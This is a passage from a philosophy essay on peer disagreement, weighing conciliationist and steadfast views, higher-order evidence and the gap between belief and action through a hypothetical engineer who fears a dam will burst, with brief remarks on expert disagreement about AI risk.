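Kelly thinks conciliationists lose sight of the evidence the peers disagree about. Christensen restates Kelly's argument with two peers called Right and Wrong. Right gives a claim a 20% probability, which is what their shared evidence supports, and Wrong gives it 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, and it no longer matters that Right read the evidence correctly. In a second case the evidence again supports 20%, but the two peers start at 70% and 90% and meet at 80%. Both initial estimates are far too high, and Kelly doubts that averaging them makes 80% rational.

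On his total evidence view, what someone should believe depends on both the original evidence and other people's opinions. Right should raise the estimate above 20% but keep it below 50%.

Christensen replies that a rule for responding to disagreement deals with one piece of evidence and cannot repair earlier mistakes. Wrong still has a reason to lower his estimate further, because of the evidence he misread. But Christensen thinks that Right should move to about 50%. An outsider who had studied the evidence herself could count Right's opinion as support for her own reading. Right can't count that opinion as extra support, just as a diner who calculates $43 learns nothing more from noticing that he got $43.

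Suppose the rock cores and readings really do support 60%. On the total evidence view, the engineer may then stay above the straight average of 10.5%, perhaps well above it. But she may not stay at 60%, because the nine opinions are also part of her total evidence. Kelly offers no formula for how much they count. If the cores and readings instead support 5%, she should end up below 10.5%. She cannot tell by introspection whether she is in Right's position or Wrong's.

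The view helps even less with AI. The evidence consists largely of arguments, analogies and the behaviour of systems much weaker than the ones in dispute, and the experts disagree about what it supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement makes a similar point about controversial questions in general, where first-order evidence is often too weak to offset much dissent.

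Kelly once argued that a person who read the evidence correctly could keep her estimate unchanged, because two peers' equally weighted opinions cancel out and leave only the original evidence. He has since abandoned this argument, and it wouldn't have helped the engineer anyway, since one opinion doesn't cancel nine. Titelbaum reaches the same conclusion by arguing that a false belief about what rationality requires is always itself a failure of rationality, so misleading testimony can never make it rational to give up a correct response to the evidence. This "right reasons" view would support the full 60%, provided the evidence does, however many experts disagreed. Many philosophers think this is too much to accept. Its defenders can reply that a correct inference is still correct when people deny it.

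### Can both sides be rational?

The engineer might accept that her colleagues have reasoned well and still see no reason to change her estimate. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can allow more than one rational response. If it is true, experts can disagree without any of them having reasoned badly.

Christensen tests the idea on two doctors with a dangerously ill patient whose symptoms only two theories could explain. Theory A is simpler, and theory B fits the data slightly better. The first doctor cares more about simplicity and gives A 65%, while the second cares more about fit and gives A 35%. The treatment for A is excruciating, but if A is true, it is far more likely than the other treatment to save the patient. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to say that his colleague's 35% is as well supported as his own 65%, but order the painful treatment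 because he happened to arrive at 65%. If her way of weighing the evidence is generally as accurate as his, he has no reason to think that his is more accurate this time, and if hers is generally less accurate, he shouldn't call it equally rational.

This is a strong argument, but it may not be entirely about belief. Putting the patient through the pain seems to be the worst part of the example. A doctor could keep his 65% estimate and still think that, given his colleague's view, he should not impose such a treatment on that basis. He would then be applying the direct claim, not conciliationism.

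Unlike the total evidence view, permissivism could support the engineer's 60% estimate itself, but it would have to permit a very wide spread of estimates. The first doctor's odds on theory A are about 3.4 times his colleague's, whereas the engineer's odds on a burst are 28.5 times the operator's. Engineers can check against past dams how much weight a bad seepage reading deserves, so it is hard to believe that the evidence permits estimates this far apart. AI is a better case for permissivism, because there is no such record and people start with different assumptions about whether the history of earlier technologies is any guide. But anyone who defends a high estimate this way must accept that some of the low ones are rational too.

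Justin thinks that conciliationists can accept permissivism and keep their view. Two people who reason faultlessly from different starting assumptions may both be rational, but they can't both have the most accurate credence, and he defines peers by how likely they are to be accurate. The engineer may therefore have reached 60% rationally and still have good reason to doubt that it is accurate. A permissivist could answer that the engineer has to judge accuracy from some set of starting assumptions, and that 60% still looks best by hers. She is not obviously irrational to say so, though the operator can say the same about 5%.

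### Trusting one's own judgement

Everyone has to rely on their own faculties, even to decide whom else to rely on. Richard Foley, whom Christensen quotes, infers from this that disagreeing with someone can by itself cancel the credit we would otherwise give their view, since "by my lights, the person has become unreliable". Foley has in mind people we know little about, but the engineer knows a lot about the nine, including that they are as competent as she is.

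David Enoch's version is more moderate. He would say that the engineer is comparing the operator's opinion with what she takes to be the facts about the dam, not just with her own opinion. She may therefore treat the disagreement as a sign that the operator has made a mistake, and lower her trust in him more than her trust in herself. But Enoch thinks she should lower both and also become less confident about the dam, so his argument supports a figure above the average rather than 60%.

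Justin objects that this counts the disagreement twice. If she attributes it to the operator's mistake, she has explained it and has no further reason to lower her estimate. If she takes it as evidence of her own mistake, she can't also count it as evidence against him. He adds that people can trust their faculties in general and still take seriously any evidence that those faculties have failed on a particular occasion.

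Self-trust also helps less as the number of critics grows. Suppose the engineer gives her own opinion as much weight as those of three colleagues. The weighted average of her estimate and those of all nine colleagues is (3 × 60 + 9 × 5) / 12, or 18.75%. To stay at 50%, she would have to give herself the weight of about forty colleagues.

She might say instead that she has evidence the others lack. Years of work on similar sites may have given her a feel for the rock that she can't put into words, and Peter van Inwagen has defended steadfastness by appealing to such insight. Richard Feldman replies with a case in which two people with equally good eyesight look out at a college lawn. One seems to see the dean there, and the other seems to see nobody. Neither can share the experience, but each knows that the other has had one, and both should become less confident. The other engineers presumably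 have a feel for rock as well. Similarly, a researcher whose work on AI systems has left her with a strong sense of danger will meet sceptics who work on the same systems and have the opposite sense.

Holding out against the majority often seems more respectable when the question is moral. Fritz and McPherson, in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, point out that it is natural to keep believing that homosexuality is permissible while knowing how many people, past and present, have disagreed. They do not commit to a general difference between moral and factual disputes, but they give a reason to think that high stakes would not explain one. If some friends are calculating the code that will disarm a bomb, and many of them get a different number from yours, you should become less confident in your number, even though thousands of people may die if the group enters the wrong one. The dispute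 about the dam is also factual, and so is most of the dispute about AI, if Koçak and colleagues are right that few of its root disagreements concern values.

### Does conciliationism defeat itself?

Philosophers who know the arguments equally well disagree about conciliationism, so its supporters apparently ought to lose confidence in it. Dixon, whose 2024 paper Justin sets out to answer, argues that peers should suspend belief in any claim they know they disagree about, and that because they know they disagree about conciliationism, they should suspend belief in it. He adds that any argument its defenders give in reply will almost certainly contain a premise that some peer rejects, and they will have to suspend belief in that premise too.

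One reply is that a view can be true even if circumstances make it unreasonable to believe. Christensen illustrates this with a principle he calls Minimal Humility, which says that if someone accepts a claim after ten minutes of casual thought, then learns that 1,000 people, most of them cleverer and better informed, have independently and unanimously rejected it after long study, she should stop believing it. Hardly anyone would deny this principle. Yet anyone who had accepted it after ten minutes' thought would have to give it up if 1,000 such people rejected it, and that possibility doesn't make it false. Elga replies instead that a fundamental principle about how to form beliefs has to exempt itself. Critics call the exemption arbitrary.

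Justin replies that Dixon's argument depends on treating belief as all or nothing. With degrees of belief, peers can disagree and still end up fairly confident. If eight of ten equally able philosophers gave conciliationism 80% and the other two gave it 10%, the average would be 66%, and somebody who adopted that figure would still think the view probably true. So a conciliationist need not always undermine herself. Whether she does depends on how opinion is actually distributed among philosophers, which Justin does not try to measure. In the 3:16 AM interview *disagreement 1*, Christensen admits half-jokingly that he is probably a bit more confident in conciliationism than a consistent conciliationist would be.

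None of this gives the engineer a reason to stay at 60%. If conciliationism is in doubt, so are the views that oppose it. Someone evenly split on whether her estimate should be 10.5% or 60% might reasonably settle at about 35%.

### What stubborn scientists contribute

Philosophers of science tend to be more sympathetic to people who keep their views when their peers disagree. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, discuss Johan Giesecke and Neil Ferguson, who disagreed publicly early in the COVID-19 pandemic about how deadly the virus was and how much severe restrictions would help in the long run. If both had moved to the middle, each might have lost the motive to develop and test his own account. A field in which everyone compromises early can settle on a false theory before anyone has found the evidence against it. Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that scientists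 face a real conflict between two norms, conciliation and steadfastness. Conciliation tends to suit short disputes in which nobody can gather more evidence, while steadfastness tends to suit disputes that further research may resolve.

Computer simulations give this some support. Igor Douven modelled groups of agents who received noisy information about a true value. Those who ignored one another quickly got moderately close to it but then stopped improving, while those who averaged their opinions with similar ones were slower but ended up closer. *The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, argues that this result depends too much on how heavily Douven made his agents weigh one another's opinions. Its model represents theories as slot machines with unknown rates of success. In each round, the simulated scientists choose a machine to test, share their data, revise their credences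 and then share those too. Steadfast groups do better when the scientists always test the theory they currently believe in most, but conciliation does no harm when they also explore other theories.

The benefit therefore seems to come from continuing to investigate a theory, which doesn't require continuing to believe it. A scientist can lower her credence to the average and still spend ten years testing an idea everyone else has given up on. Even where stubborn belief helps the field, it need not make the stubborn person likely to be right. If ten scientists each hold out for a different theory, at most one of them is correct, but they may find out which one sooner than if they had all compromised.

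On Cocchiaro and Trpin's criterion, the engineer should conciliate, because the water will rise before anyone can take another core. Research on AI risk will go on for years, so the field may well gain if some people stay at 60% and others at 1%. But they contribute experiments, arguments and criticism, which other people can check and reject. Injuring the operator would not help anyone understand the dam, and nobody could undo the injury if the engineer turned out to be wrong. Even if steadfastness helps inquiry, that does not by itself permit her to harm him.

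### Granting the engineer her estimate

Conciliationists have the stronger argument about the dam, especially with nine dissenters, but the engineer's 60% estimate could still be rational. She may have read the evidence correctly, and the right reasons view may be true. Or the evidence may allow an unusually wide range of rational responses that includes both 60% and 5%. Neither possibility is absurd, so suppose that one of them holds and that she rationally remains at 60% after seeing the nine estimates. This is also the harder case for anyone who thinks that dissent can remove a permission to harm. If the nine can remove her permission while she is rationally at 60%, she would hardly have one at 10.5%.

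## Can a person keep a belief and still decline to act on it?

If nine dissenters can take away the engineer's permission to injure the operator without changing her 60% estimate, there must be a gap between what justifies holding a belief and what justifies acting on it. Standard decision theory leaves no obvious room for this belief-action gap. On that theory, a rational agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by her own credence that it will occur, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total, so other people's credences matter only if they change hers.

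### The charge of incoherence

The objection to a gap between belief and action is clearest in a choice that harms nobody. Suppose the filling is still a week away and the engineer's own family lives below the dam. She would send her children to their grandparents whether she put the risk at 60%, at 10% or at the operator's 5%. But whether she should move her furniture depends on the estimate. It is worth $10,000 and would cost $3,000 to move, so moving it makes sense if the chance of a flood is above 30%. If she puts the chance at 60% but leaves the furniture because her colleagues put it at 5%, then by her own estimate she accepts an expected loss of $6,000 to save $3,000, and nobody else benefits.

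Switching between two figures would be worse. If a ticket pays $100 if the dam bursts, someone acting on a 10% chance would sell it for $10, and someone acting on a 60% chance would buy it for $60. An engineer who did both would lose $50 whether or not the dam burst. She could avoid this by using 10% for everything, but then it would be unclear in what sense she still believed 60%. Many philosophers, following Frank Ramsey, understand a credence partly as a readiness to bet. On that view, if she bets, insures and moves house as someone with a credence of 10% would, her own credence is about 10%.

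Ferrari and Pedersen, in *Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, also tie belief to action. They call a belief internally rational if it fits the believer's own experiences and other attitudes, and one condition is that it triggers the right actions when the occasion arises. Their example is Joe, who hallucinates that his flatmate is at the table eating pasta. If he believes that she wants wine and he always likes to oblige her, he will fetch a bottle. By this test, something would be wrong with a 60% estimate that never led the engineer to act.

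This objection works well against someone who discounts her belief everywhere, but less well against someone who discounts it only when she is about to injure another person. The same credence can justify a minor precaution but not a drastic one. A 30% chance of rain is a reason to take an umbrella but not to cancel a wedding. So the engineer can coherently move her furniture at 60% confidence and refuse to injure the operator at the same confidence, because injuring a harmless man is much worse than moving furniture for nothing.

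So far, though, the dissent has made no difference. The direct claim was about two engineers who are both 60% confident that the dam will burst and who face the same stakes, but nine peers disagree with only one of them. Decision theory treats the two alike unless the possible outcomes differ in value, and perhaps they do. Let G be the good that injuring the operator would do if the dam would otherwise burst, and L the harm it would do if the dam would hold anyway, including any extra weight his rights deserve. At 60%, the engineer whose peers disagree should go ahead only if 0.6 × G is greater than 0.4 × L. If L equals G, she should. But suppose injuring a harmless man is twice as bad after nine equally able judges have said that he is harmless. Then L is 2G, 0.4 × L is 0.8 × G, and she should hold back.

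Her credence is the same in both calculations. Decision theory puts few limits on what a rational person may value, so she can value the outcomes this way without being incoherent. But it gives her no reason to think that dissent makes the injury worse, and that claim needs a moral argument.

### Pedersen's argument from irrational action

Pedersen holds that acting rationally requires a high enough credence that the act will succeed, and he uses this principle to argue against some steadfast views. The credence required depends on the situation, including the available alternatives, the evidence, the urgency and the stakes.

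Pedersen then describes two doctors who have the same evidence. Dr Fraenkel has a credence of 0.9 in a claim that must be true for a planned action to succeed, and the action requires a credence of at least 0.85. Dr Cohen, whom Fraenkel regards as a peer, has a credence of only 0.3. Fraenkel goes ahead anyway. Pedersen thinks this is plainly not rational, because Fraenkel fails to meet the condition on credence. On a strong steadfast view, Fraenkel may stay at 0.9, which is above 0.85, so someone who holds this view can't say that the condition has failed. On the equal weight view, Fraenkel should drop to 0.6, so the condition does fail. Pedersen concludes that the strong steadfast view is mistaken.

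The result would be the same if the action required any credence between 0.6 and 0.9. If it required 0.85, Cohen's credence could be anything below 0.8. Christensen reasons in much the same way about his two doctors. He grants that a doctor who is right to be 65% confident should prescribe the excruciating treatment, so if prescribing it seems wrong, the doctor shouldn't simply stay at 65%.

The same calculation for the dam gives a range of required credences within which dissent would change the verdict.

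| Who acts | Credence if steadfast | Credence after averaging | Required credences for which dissent matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraenkel, against Cohen | 90% | 60% | Between 60% and 90% |
| The engineer, against the operator alone | 60% | 32.5% | Between 32.5% and 60% |
| The engineer, against all nine | 60% | 10.5% | Between 10.5% and 60% |

If injuring the operator requires 85% confidence, the engineer was never permitted to do it, whatever her colleagues think. If it requires 50%, she meets the requirement only if she keeps her own estimate of 60% instead of averaging it with theirs. In cases like the second, Pedersen could explain why she must not act, but only by denying that she may stay at 60%. His argument therefore supports the indirect claim and counts against the direct claim, which assumes that she can rationally keep her estimate.

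Pedersen's attack doesn't affect every steadfast view in the same way. Tebben (2013) argues in *Peer Disagreement and the Limits of Coherent Error Attribution* that one should usually stand firm against a single peer but moderate one's beliefs when many disagree. Peers share their evidence and ability, so when they disagree, at least one of them must have reasoned badly. A single error is easy to explain as a lapse, just as a great baseball player such as Derek Jeter can miss one curve ball and still be able to hit them. If he misses twenty in a row, he probably can't. On Tebben's view, Fraenkel may normally stay at 0.9 against Cohen alone, which is the sort of judgement Pedersen attacks, but the engineer should come down from 60% because nine people disagree with her.

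### What steadfast philosophers can reply

They can deny that Fraenkel acts irrationally. If the evidence supports 0.9 and Fraenkel has read it correctly, then going ahead is rational, and seems reckless only because we imagine a doctor who may have misread the evidence. If Fraenkel has misread it, that error makes the action irrational, whatever Cohen thinks. This reply is consistent, but it would let Fraenkel go ahead over the objections of any number of equally good doctors. A hospital would surely forbid that, though it might do so under a rule adopted in advance that applies regardless of what Fraenkel should believe on the day.

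Ferrari and Pedersen suggest softening the reply by distinguishing internal rationality from external rationality, which depends on whether a reliable process or a properly working faculty produced the belief. On their reading, defenders of the right reasons view have external rationality in mind. Fraenkel's credence could then be externally rational even if acting on it was irrational from Fraenkel's own point of view. Ferrari and Pedersen think both kinds of rationality matter, so a steadfast philosopher could accept Pedersen's verdict about the action without giving up the credence. This would not help the engineer much, since a kind of rationality she can't confirm is a poor basis for injuring someone.

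Another reply is that dissent raises the credence Fraenkel needs in order to act and leaves Fraenkel's actual credence unchanged. On Pedersen's view, the required credence depends on the alternatives, and Cohen's objection may draw attention to an alternative, such as running another test. But if the test is worth running when Fraenkel's credence is 0.9, it was already worth running before Cohen objected, unless Cohen has changed Fraenkel's opinion about what it would show. In the dam case, there is also no time for another test.

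A more promising reply is to explain the verdict on moral grounds. Pedersen's condition is necessary but not sufficient for rational action, so Fraenkel can meet it and still do wrong. Perhaps a doctor must not seriously endanger a patient by acting on a judgement that a competent colleague rejects. Pedersen allows that an action can fail several conditions at once, but he thinks the epistemic features of his case are enough to make Fraenkel's action non-rational.

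One can test this by changing who bears the risk. Suppose Christensen's diner hears that his friend got $45 and immediately stakes his savings on $43. He seems irrational, and a duty to other people can't explain why, since he risks only his own money. The fact that he should have become less confident does explain it. Now suppose Fraenkel is ill and wants a painful and dangerous treatment despite Cohen's objections. This may be foolhardy, but it hardly wrongs anyone. Giving the same treatment to an unconscious patient over Cohen's objections does seem to wrong the patient, and it wouldn't if every competent colleague had agreed. The pain and danger are the same in both versions, so part of what is disturbing about the medical cases looks moral. Pedersen is probably right that some disputed actions are irrational because the agent should have become less confident, but dissent may also count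 against an action in other ways.

### Accepting less than one believes

People often reason from premises they don't believe, and they sometimes have to set aside things they do believe. A defence lawyer argues from the premise that her client is innocent, whatever she privately thinks, and a juror who overhears damning gossip has to ignore it even if he believes it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it.

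There is also independent reason to doubt that belief and action always go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement describes a doctor, Laksha, who finds the case for surgery exactly as good as the case for medication. She can reasonably choose either without believing it is better. Gao (2017), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, gives counterexamples to the norm that it is appropriate to treat a claim as a reason for acting if and only if one knows it. One can properly act on a claim without knowing it, and it can be improper to act on a claim one knows.

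In *Persistent disagreement*, Elgin gives a reason to separate belief from action in disputes between peers. She argues that nobody chooses what to believe. She regards David Lewis as a far better philosopher than she is, and she can't refute his argument that infinitely many other worlds are as real as this one. But she finds the conclusion incredible and can't make herself believe it, so she denies that she ought to. She compares debates about whether one should suspend belief to debates about whether one should be less than six feet tall. Actions, by contrast, are voluntary, though Elgin finds it awkward that "rational" would then mean one thing for beliefs and another for actions. The engineer may take her colleagues seriously and still find that her estimate is 60%. People can reasonably demand that she not injure anyone by acting on that estimate, even though they can't reasonably demand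 that she change it by an act of will.

Elgin uses acceptance to argue for standing firm. According to *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, she wants the debate about disagreement to be about what peers should accept. She imagines Jack, a palaeontologist who refuses to accept anything his peers dispute and so has few premises left to work from. She thinks that when the evidence is equivocal and both sides are competent, it may be better if some peers continue to reason and act on one view while others do so on its rival.

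Elgin's argument doesn't give the engineer permission to harm. Elgin defines acceptance as a willingness to use a claim as a premise in inference, or as a basis for action "where our interests are cognitive". Jack, for example, might dig in one valley instead of another because he accepts a theory. Injuring the operator serves no cognitive interest. But the argument doesn't require the engineer to hold back either, because it gives inquirers a reason to keep accepting disputed claims. A case for restraint based on acceptance would need a reason for the engineer to accept less than she believes.

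If she accepted that the dam will hold, she would have to leave her furniture where it is and stop arguing with the operator. A narrower policy makes more sense, in which she refuses to treat the operator as a threat when deciding what she may do to him but uses her 60% for everything else. She would still price the $100 ticket at $60 every time, so nobody could exploit her by trading it. The policy is coherent, but it applies only to decisions about harming him, so the reason for adopting it must have something to do with what she owes him.

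The engineer would also do well to keep disagreeing sincerely rather than adopt her colleagues' figure out of politeness. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* cites a 2001 experiment by Nemeth and colleagues that compared groups containing a real dissenter with groups in which someone merely played devil's advocate. The groups with real dissent performed better. Nemeth and colleagues speculate that hearing a devil's advocate may leave people more convinced of their original view, because they think they have now considered the alternatives. This qualifies the suggestion that a scientist can give up a theory and still test it just as usefully. If sincere conviction does help a group, the engineer has a reason to keep her belief and keep voicing it, and that reason holds even if she doesn't act on the belief alone.

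### Jackson's two attitudes

Jackson (2021), in *Dilemmas, Disagreement, and Dualism*, at first seems to offer better support for a gap between belief and action. She defends combining a conciliatory view about credence with a steadfast view about belief. Belief here is all or nothing, so a person believes a claim, disbelieves it or withholds belief. On the theory she calls belief–credence dualism, belief and credence are separate states of mind, and neither is a form of the other. Believing something lets a person take a stand on it, whereas even a credence of 0.9 leaves open the possibility that it is false. Credences are better for tracking the precise strength of the evidence. Someone buying car insurance, for example, needs to consider how likely she is to crash, and it isn't enough to notice that she has no belief either way.

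If belief and credence are separate attitudes, disagreement might change both, neither, or only one. Jackson argues that learning of a peer's dissent should change one's credence but not one's belief. The engineer could go on believing that the dam will burst, and nobody could call her spineless. But her credence would fall, perhaps to 10.5%, the straight average, though Jackson doesn't commit to any one formula. She would then have a good reason to hold back, because she would estimate the risk to be much lower.

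That is no help to someone whose credence stays at 60%. It is another version of the indirect claim. The proposal may not even protect the engineer's belief. Some philosophers hold that a person may believe a claim only if her rational credence in it is above a threshold. If that threshold were 70%, the engineer should never have believed outright that the dam would burst. Jackson thinks her argument gives some reason to set the threshold low or abandon it. She also considers limiting her proposal to beliefs central to a person's life, such as religious, political and moral ones. Under that limit, diners who disagree about a bill should revise both their beliefs and their credences.

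Related proposals have the same limitation. Buchak, in *A Faithful Response to Disagreement*, holds that peers' dissent significantly shifts the balance of the evidence, but that people should keep certain important beliefs even when the new evidence wouldn't support adopting them. Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, distinguishes two senses of rational belief. In the first, we aim to believe what is most probably true on all our evidence, including what peers and authorities tell us, so we should suspend belief when peers disagree. In the second, we rely only on objective evidence and argument, even if this makes us less likely to be right, so we should keep our belief. Everett's distinction would let the engineer defend her 60% as her own reading of the rock. But if she wants to know how likely the town is to drown, she should use everything she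 knows, including the nine opinions.

Jackson also lists the opposite of the combination she defends, changing one's belief while keeping one's credence. This fits the engineer much better. If she may harm someone only when she believes outright that he is a threat, and her colleagues' dissent removes that belief but leaves her 60% confident, then it removes her permission too. Jackson rejects this combination because belief is too coarse. If one peer believes a claim and another withholds belief, they have no intermediate position to adopt. That objection is weaker when the question is whether to injure a man, since that choice has no middle option either.

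But the proposal needs two assumptions that are hard to reconcile. First, a person must be able to believe that the dam will burst while being only 60% confident that it will, or there is no belief for the dissenters to remove. Second, having that belief must be what permits an injury, but it is unclear why it would be if 60% confidence is enough for belief. The proposal also needs an explanation of how dissent could undermine the belief without changing the credence. One possible explanation is that a person may not take a stand against equally able judges when someone else will suffer for her mistake. But that is a moral reason to withhold belief, and it could equally be a direct reason not to injure him.

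### Limits on using a belief against someone

The remaining way to separate belief from action is a moral constraint on which beliefs people may use to justify harming one another. Such a constraint would not change the engineer's credence or most of what she does because of it. At 60% she could still move her furniture and beg the operator to stop, but she would not be permitted to injure him because of an estimate that so many equally able people reject.

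The law sometimes forbids people to act on what they believe. A judge who happened to see a crime may not convict the accused on the basis of what she saw if nobody proves it in court. She may be surer of his guilt than any witness could make her, but no one thinks she is incoherent when she acquits him. The rule limits what she may do with her belief, partly to protect defendants from officials who are certain but wrong. Her situation differs from the engineer's because she holds an office with known rules, another judge could take the case while she testified, and a wrongful acquittal usually does far less harm than the flooding of a town. The example shows that a person can reasonably keep a belief and decline to act on it, but it doesn't show that the engineer must do so.

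A constraint of this kind does cover someone whose credence stays high, but to support the direct claim it must also give weight to dissent itself. A rule against injuring anyone on less than 90% certainty would treat an engineer with nine dissenters the same as an equally confident engineer with none. A defender of the direct claim has to explain why the nine objections should matter, and might appeal to the risk of wronging the operator, to what one owes people who reject one's reasons, or to a policy the engineer would have adopted before studying the dam. Any of these arguments has to outweigh the 600 deaths that the engineer expects if she holds back.

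The wording of the constraint also matters. The operator, too, is about to act on a disputed belief, and the townspeople will drown if he is wrong. If nobody may put others in serious danger by acting on a belief that an equally able judge rejects, he may not fill the reservoir.

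## What does dissent show about one's own judgement?

The nine objections might affect what the engineer may do because they are evidence about her judgement as well as about the dam. Perhaps people who confidently expect a disaster that equally able judges do not expect are usually mistaken. If so, it may be wrong to injure a man on the basis of such confidence, even for someone who has reasoned well. Philosophers have mostly studied this kind of evidence through a simpler case that involves no disagreement.

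### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

In *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, Schoenfield (2018) describes a pilot, Aisha, who wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 99%. After a complicated calculation, she concludes that she has enough, which is the answer the readings support. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Pilots who do this sort of calculation at that altitude get it right only half the time. A pilot with hypoxia feels clear-headed, so Aisha can't tell by introspection whether she has it.

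Calibrationists hold that a person's confidence in her conclusion should match her expected reliability, so Aisha should lower her confidence to 50%. Steadfast philosophers hold that she should stay at 99%, because her blood oxygen level has no bearing on how much fuel she has.

Aisha might argue that she must be immune to hypoxia, since she concluded that she has enough fuel and the dials show that she does. The Independence principle rules out this argument, which a hypoxic pilot who had got the sum wrong could also make. The evidence of her altitude still counts even if she is in fact breathing normally. Christensen argues that even a flawless reasoner can get strong but misleading evidence that someone has drugged her, and that she would be irrational to disregard it.

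### How dissent differs from thin air

Christensen groups a peer's dissent with drugs and lack of sleep as evidence that one's reasoning may be faulty, but calls dissent "both less pure and less direct". It is less direct because it shows only that somebody has made a mistake, whereas altitude is known to impair reasoning. The engineer needs other information, such as everyone's past record, to judge how likely it is that the mistake is hers. Dissent is less pure because a colleague's opinion is also evidence about the dam itself.

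The two kinds of evidence can also move a belief in different directions. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* considers treating one's own reasoning as a measuring instrument. A reading from an instrument that does no better than chance should not change a person's belief, so Aisha should return to whatever probability she held before she looked at the dials, whether 50% or 80%. Suppose the engineer knew, before she opened the plans, that one in a hundred dams of this type bursts. If she then learned that she had been reasoning no better than chance, she should return to 1%, which is lower than her colleagues' estimate. Evidence that a sleepless night had impaired her reasoning this badly could therefore lower her 60% estimate more than the disagreement of nine colleagues.

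Dissent is different because its weight depends on how competent the dissenters are. Imagine ten pilots who work separately from the same dials. Nine get one answer and the tenth gets the other, and both answers were equally likely to begin with. If each pilot is right half the time, the majority is no evidence that the nine are right. If each is right 60% of the time, the odds that the nine are right are (0.6 / 0.4)⁸, or about 26 to 1. The engineer has no reason to think that she or her colleagues were short of oxygen, which makes their vote against her more worrying.

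Another difference makes the engineer's position harder than Aisha's. Someone on the ground with the same readings could do the sum for Aisha, and the altitude would give that person no reason to doubt the result. But everyone competent to check the engineer's work has already taken part in the dispute.

Even so, the cases are similar enough that a verdict on one should influence the verdict on the other. Justin argues that if evidence about a person's reliability should change her beliefs about the world at all, conciliationism probably follows. He leaves open whether such evidence should change her beliefs, because philosophers still disagree about that.

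### Can such evidence defeat a correct belief?

In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues that letting higher-order evidence defeat a belief leads to contradictory instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on higher-order evidence explains her reasoning with a version of the case in which the dials logically guarantee that Aisha has enough fuel. They still guarantee it after she notices her altitude, because new evidence doesn't remove the evidence she already had. A rational person should believe what her evidence guarantees, so Aisha should believe that she has enough fuel. But if noticing her altitude defeats that belief, she should also suspend judgement.

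One could try to avoid the conflict by exempting people who have reason to doubt themselves from the first rule. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that a person can also have reason to doubt whether she has applied the amended rule correctly, and that rule would then need its own exception. Ranking the rules raises the same problem about the ranking. Lasonen-Aarnio also considers a single enormous rule that gives the right response to every possible situation. Nobody could grasp such a rule. And if no amount of self-doubt could defeat it, it is unclear why self-doubt should defeat the simpler rule about believing what one's evidence guarantees.

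In *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Conee reads her as concluding that such evidence has only limited power to defeat beliefs, and replies that some theories of defeat escape her main argument. Christensen accepts the conflict. He thinks that Aisha faces two genuine requirements that she can't satisfy together, but that her best response is still to lower her confidence. This seems right about Aisha, although it has a drawback that he acknowledges. A pilot who reasoned perfectly and then doubted herself would end up with a belief that fits the readings less well than the one she gave up.

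His verdict is attractive partly because we imagine what Aisha would do next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry remarks that it would be shockingly irresponsible for her to set off for Hawaii with a plane full of passengers, which suggests that something is wrong with her belief. But a defender of the direct claim can answer, as with Christensen's two doctors, that the problem is with the act and that Aisha may keep her 99% confidence.

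That reply is coherent, but the example makes it look stronger than it is. Aisha can safely turn back, whereas the engineer has no comparable option. If she does so and had enough fuel after all, her passengers lose only a holiday.

### Believing a claim while doubting one's evidence for it

Someone who accepts that reply could also separate the two questions in Aisha's case. On a view called level-splitting, her belief about the fuel should follow the dials, and her belief about her own reasoning should follow the altitude. She would be confident that she has enough fuel and would also think that her evidence probably doesn't support that confidence. Lasonen-Aarnio defends a view of this kind. It would suit the direct claim well, because the engineer could stay at 60% while her doubts about her own judgement kept her from acting.

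Sophie Horowitz has made two objections to believing something while also thinking that one's evidence doesn't support it. Turnbull and Sampson describe and name both in *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement*. According to the "lucky belief" objection, if Aisha thinks that she has enough fuel but that her evidence doesn't show it, she has to suppose that she reached the truth by luck, because people usually reach true beliefs by assessing their evidence correctly. According to the "better belief" objection, she would also have to conclude that her evidence is misleading, since it points away from something she takes to be true. That conclusion is sometimes reasonable, but Aisha can identify a particular belief that she thinks her evidence doesn't support, and the obvious remedy is to revise it.

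These objections are persuasive about Aisha and the engineer, but some mismatch between the levels may be harmless. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, finds that the model of higher-order evidence he thinks most promising allows such mismatch more often than philosophers sometimes suppose. In an example from Timothy Williamson, someone glances at a clock with an unmarked face and a minute hand that jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20 minutes past. Suppose her evidence supports 50% confidence in the hand's true position and 25% in each of the neighbouring positions. She is rightly 50% confident that the hand is at 20. But if it were at 19 or 21, her evidence would support only 25% confidence in 20, so her average estimate of what her evidence supports is 37.5%. She shouldn't lower her confidence to 37.5%, because the 25% figure is correct only if the hand isn't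 at 20. The setup of the case explains this gap, but nothing comparable explains why the dam should be more likely to burst than the engineer thinks the readings support.

Turnbull and Sampson defend a narrower combination, using the example of two friends who regard each other as peers in ethics. Peyton thinks eating animals is wrong, and Brenna thinks it is permissible. Brenna, a cultural relativist, counts their culture's acceptance of meat as relevant, but Peyton doesn't. On their account, Peyton may keep her belief while granting that the considerations Brenna counts as relevant don't support it. Neither of Horowitz's objections applies, because Peyton still thinks the considerations she herself counts as relevant support her belief. She doesn't have to attribute the belief to luck, and she knows of no better-supported belief to adopt instead.

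They assume a steadfast view to reach this result. On Jennifer Lackey's version, which they use, Peyton needs two things to keep her beliefs. She needs very high justified confidence both that eating animals is wrong and that cultural acceptance is irrelevant, and she needs some information about her own state of mind that she lacks about Brenna's. If she has low confidence in either claim, she must revise it. If Brenna were an expert on the ethics of food, Peyton should probably accept Brenna's list of what is relevant.

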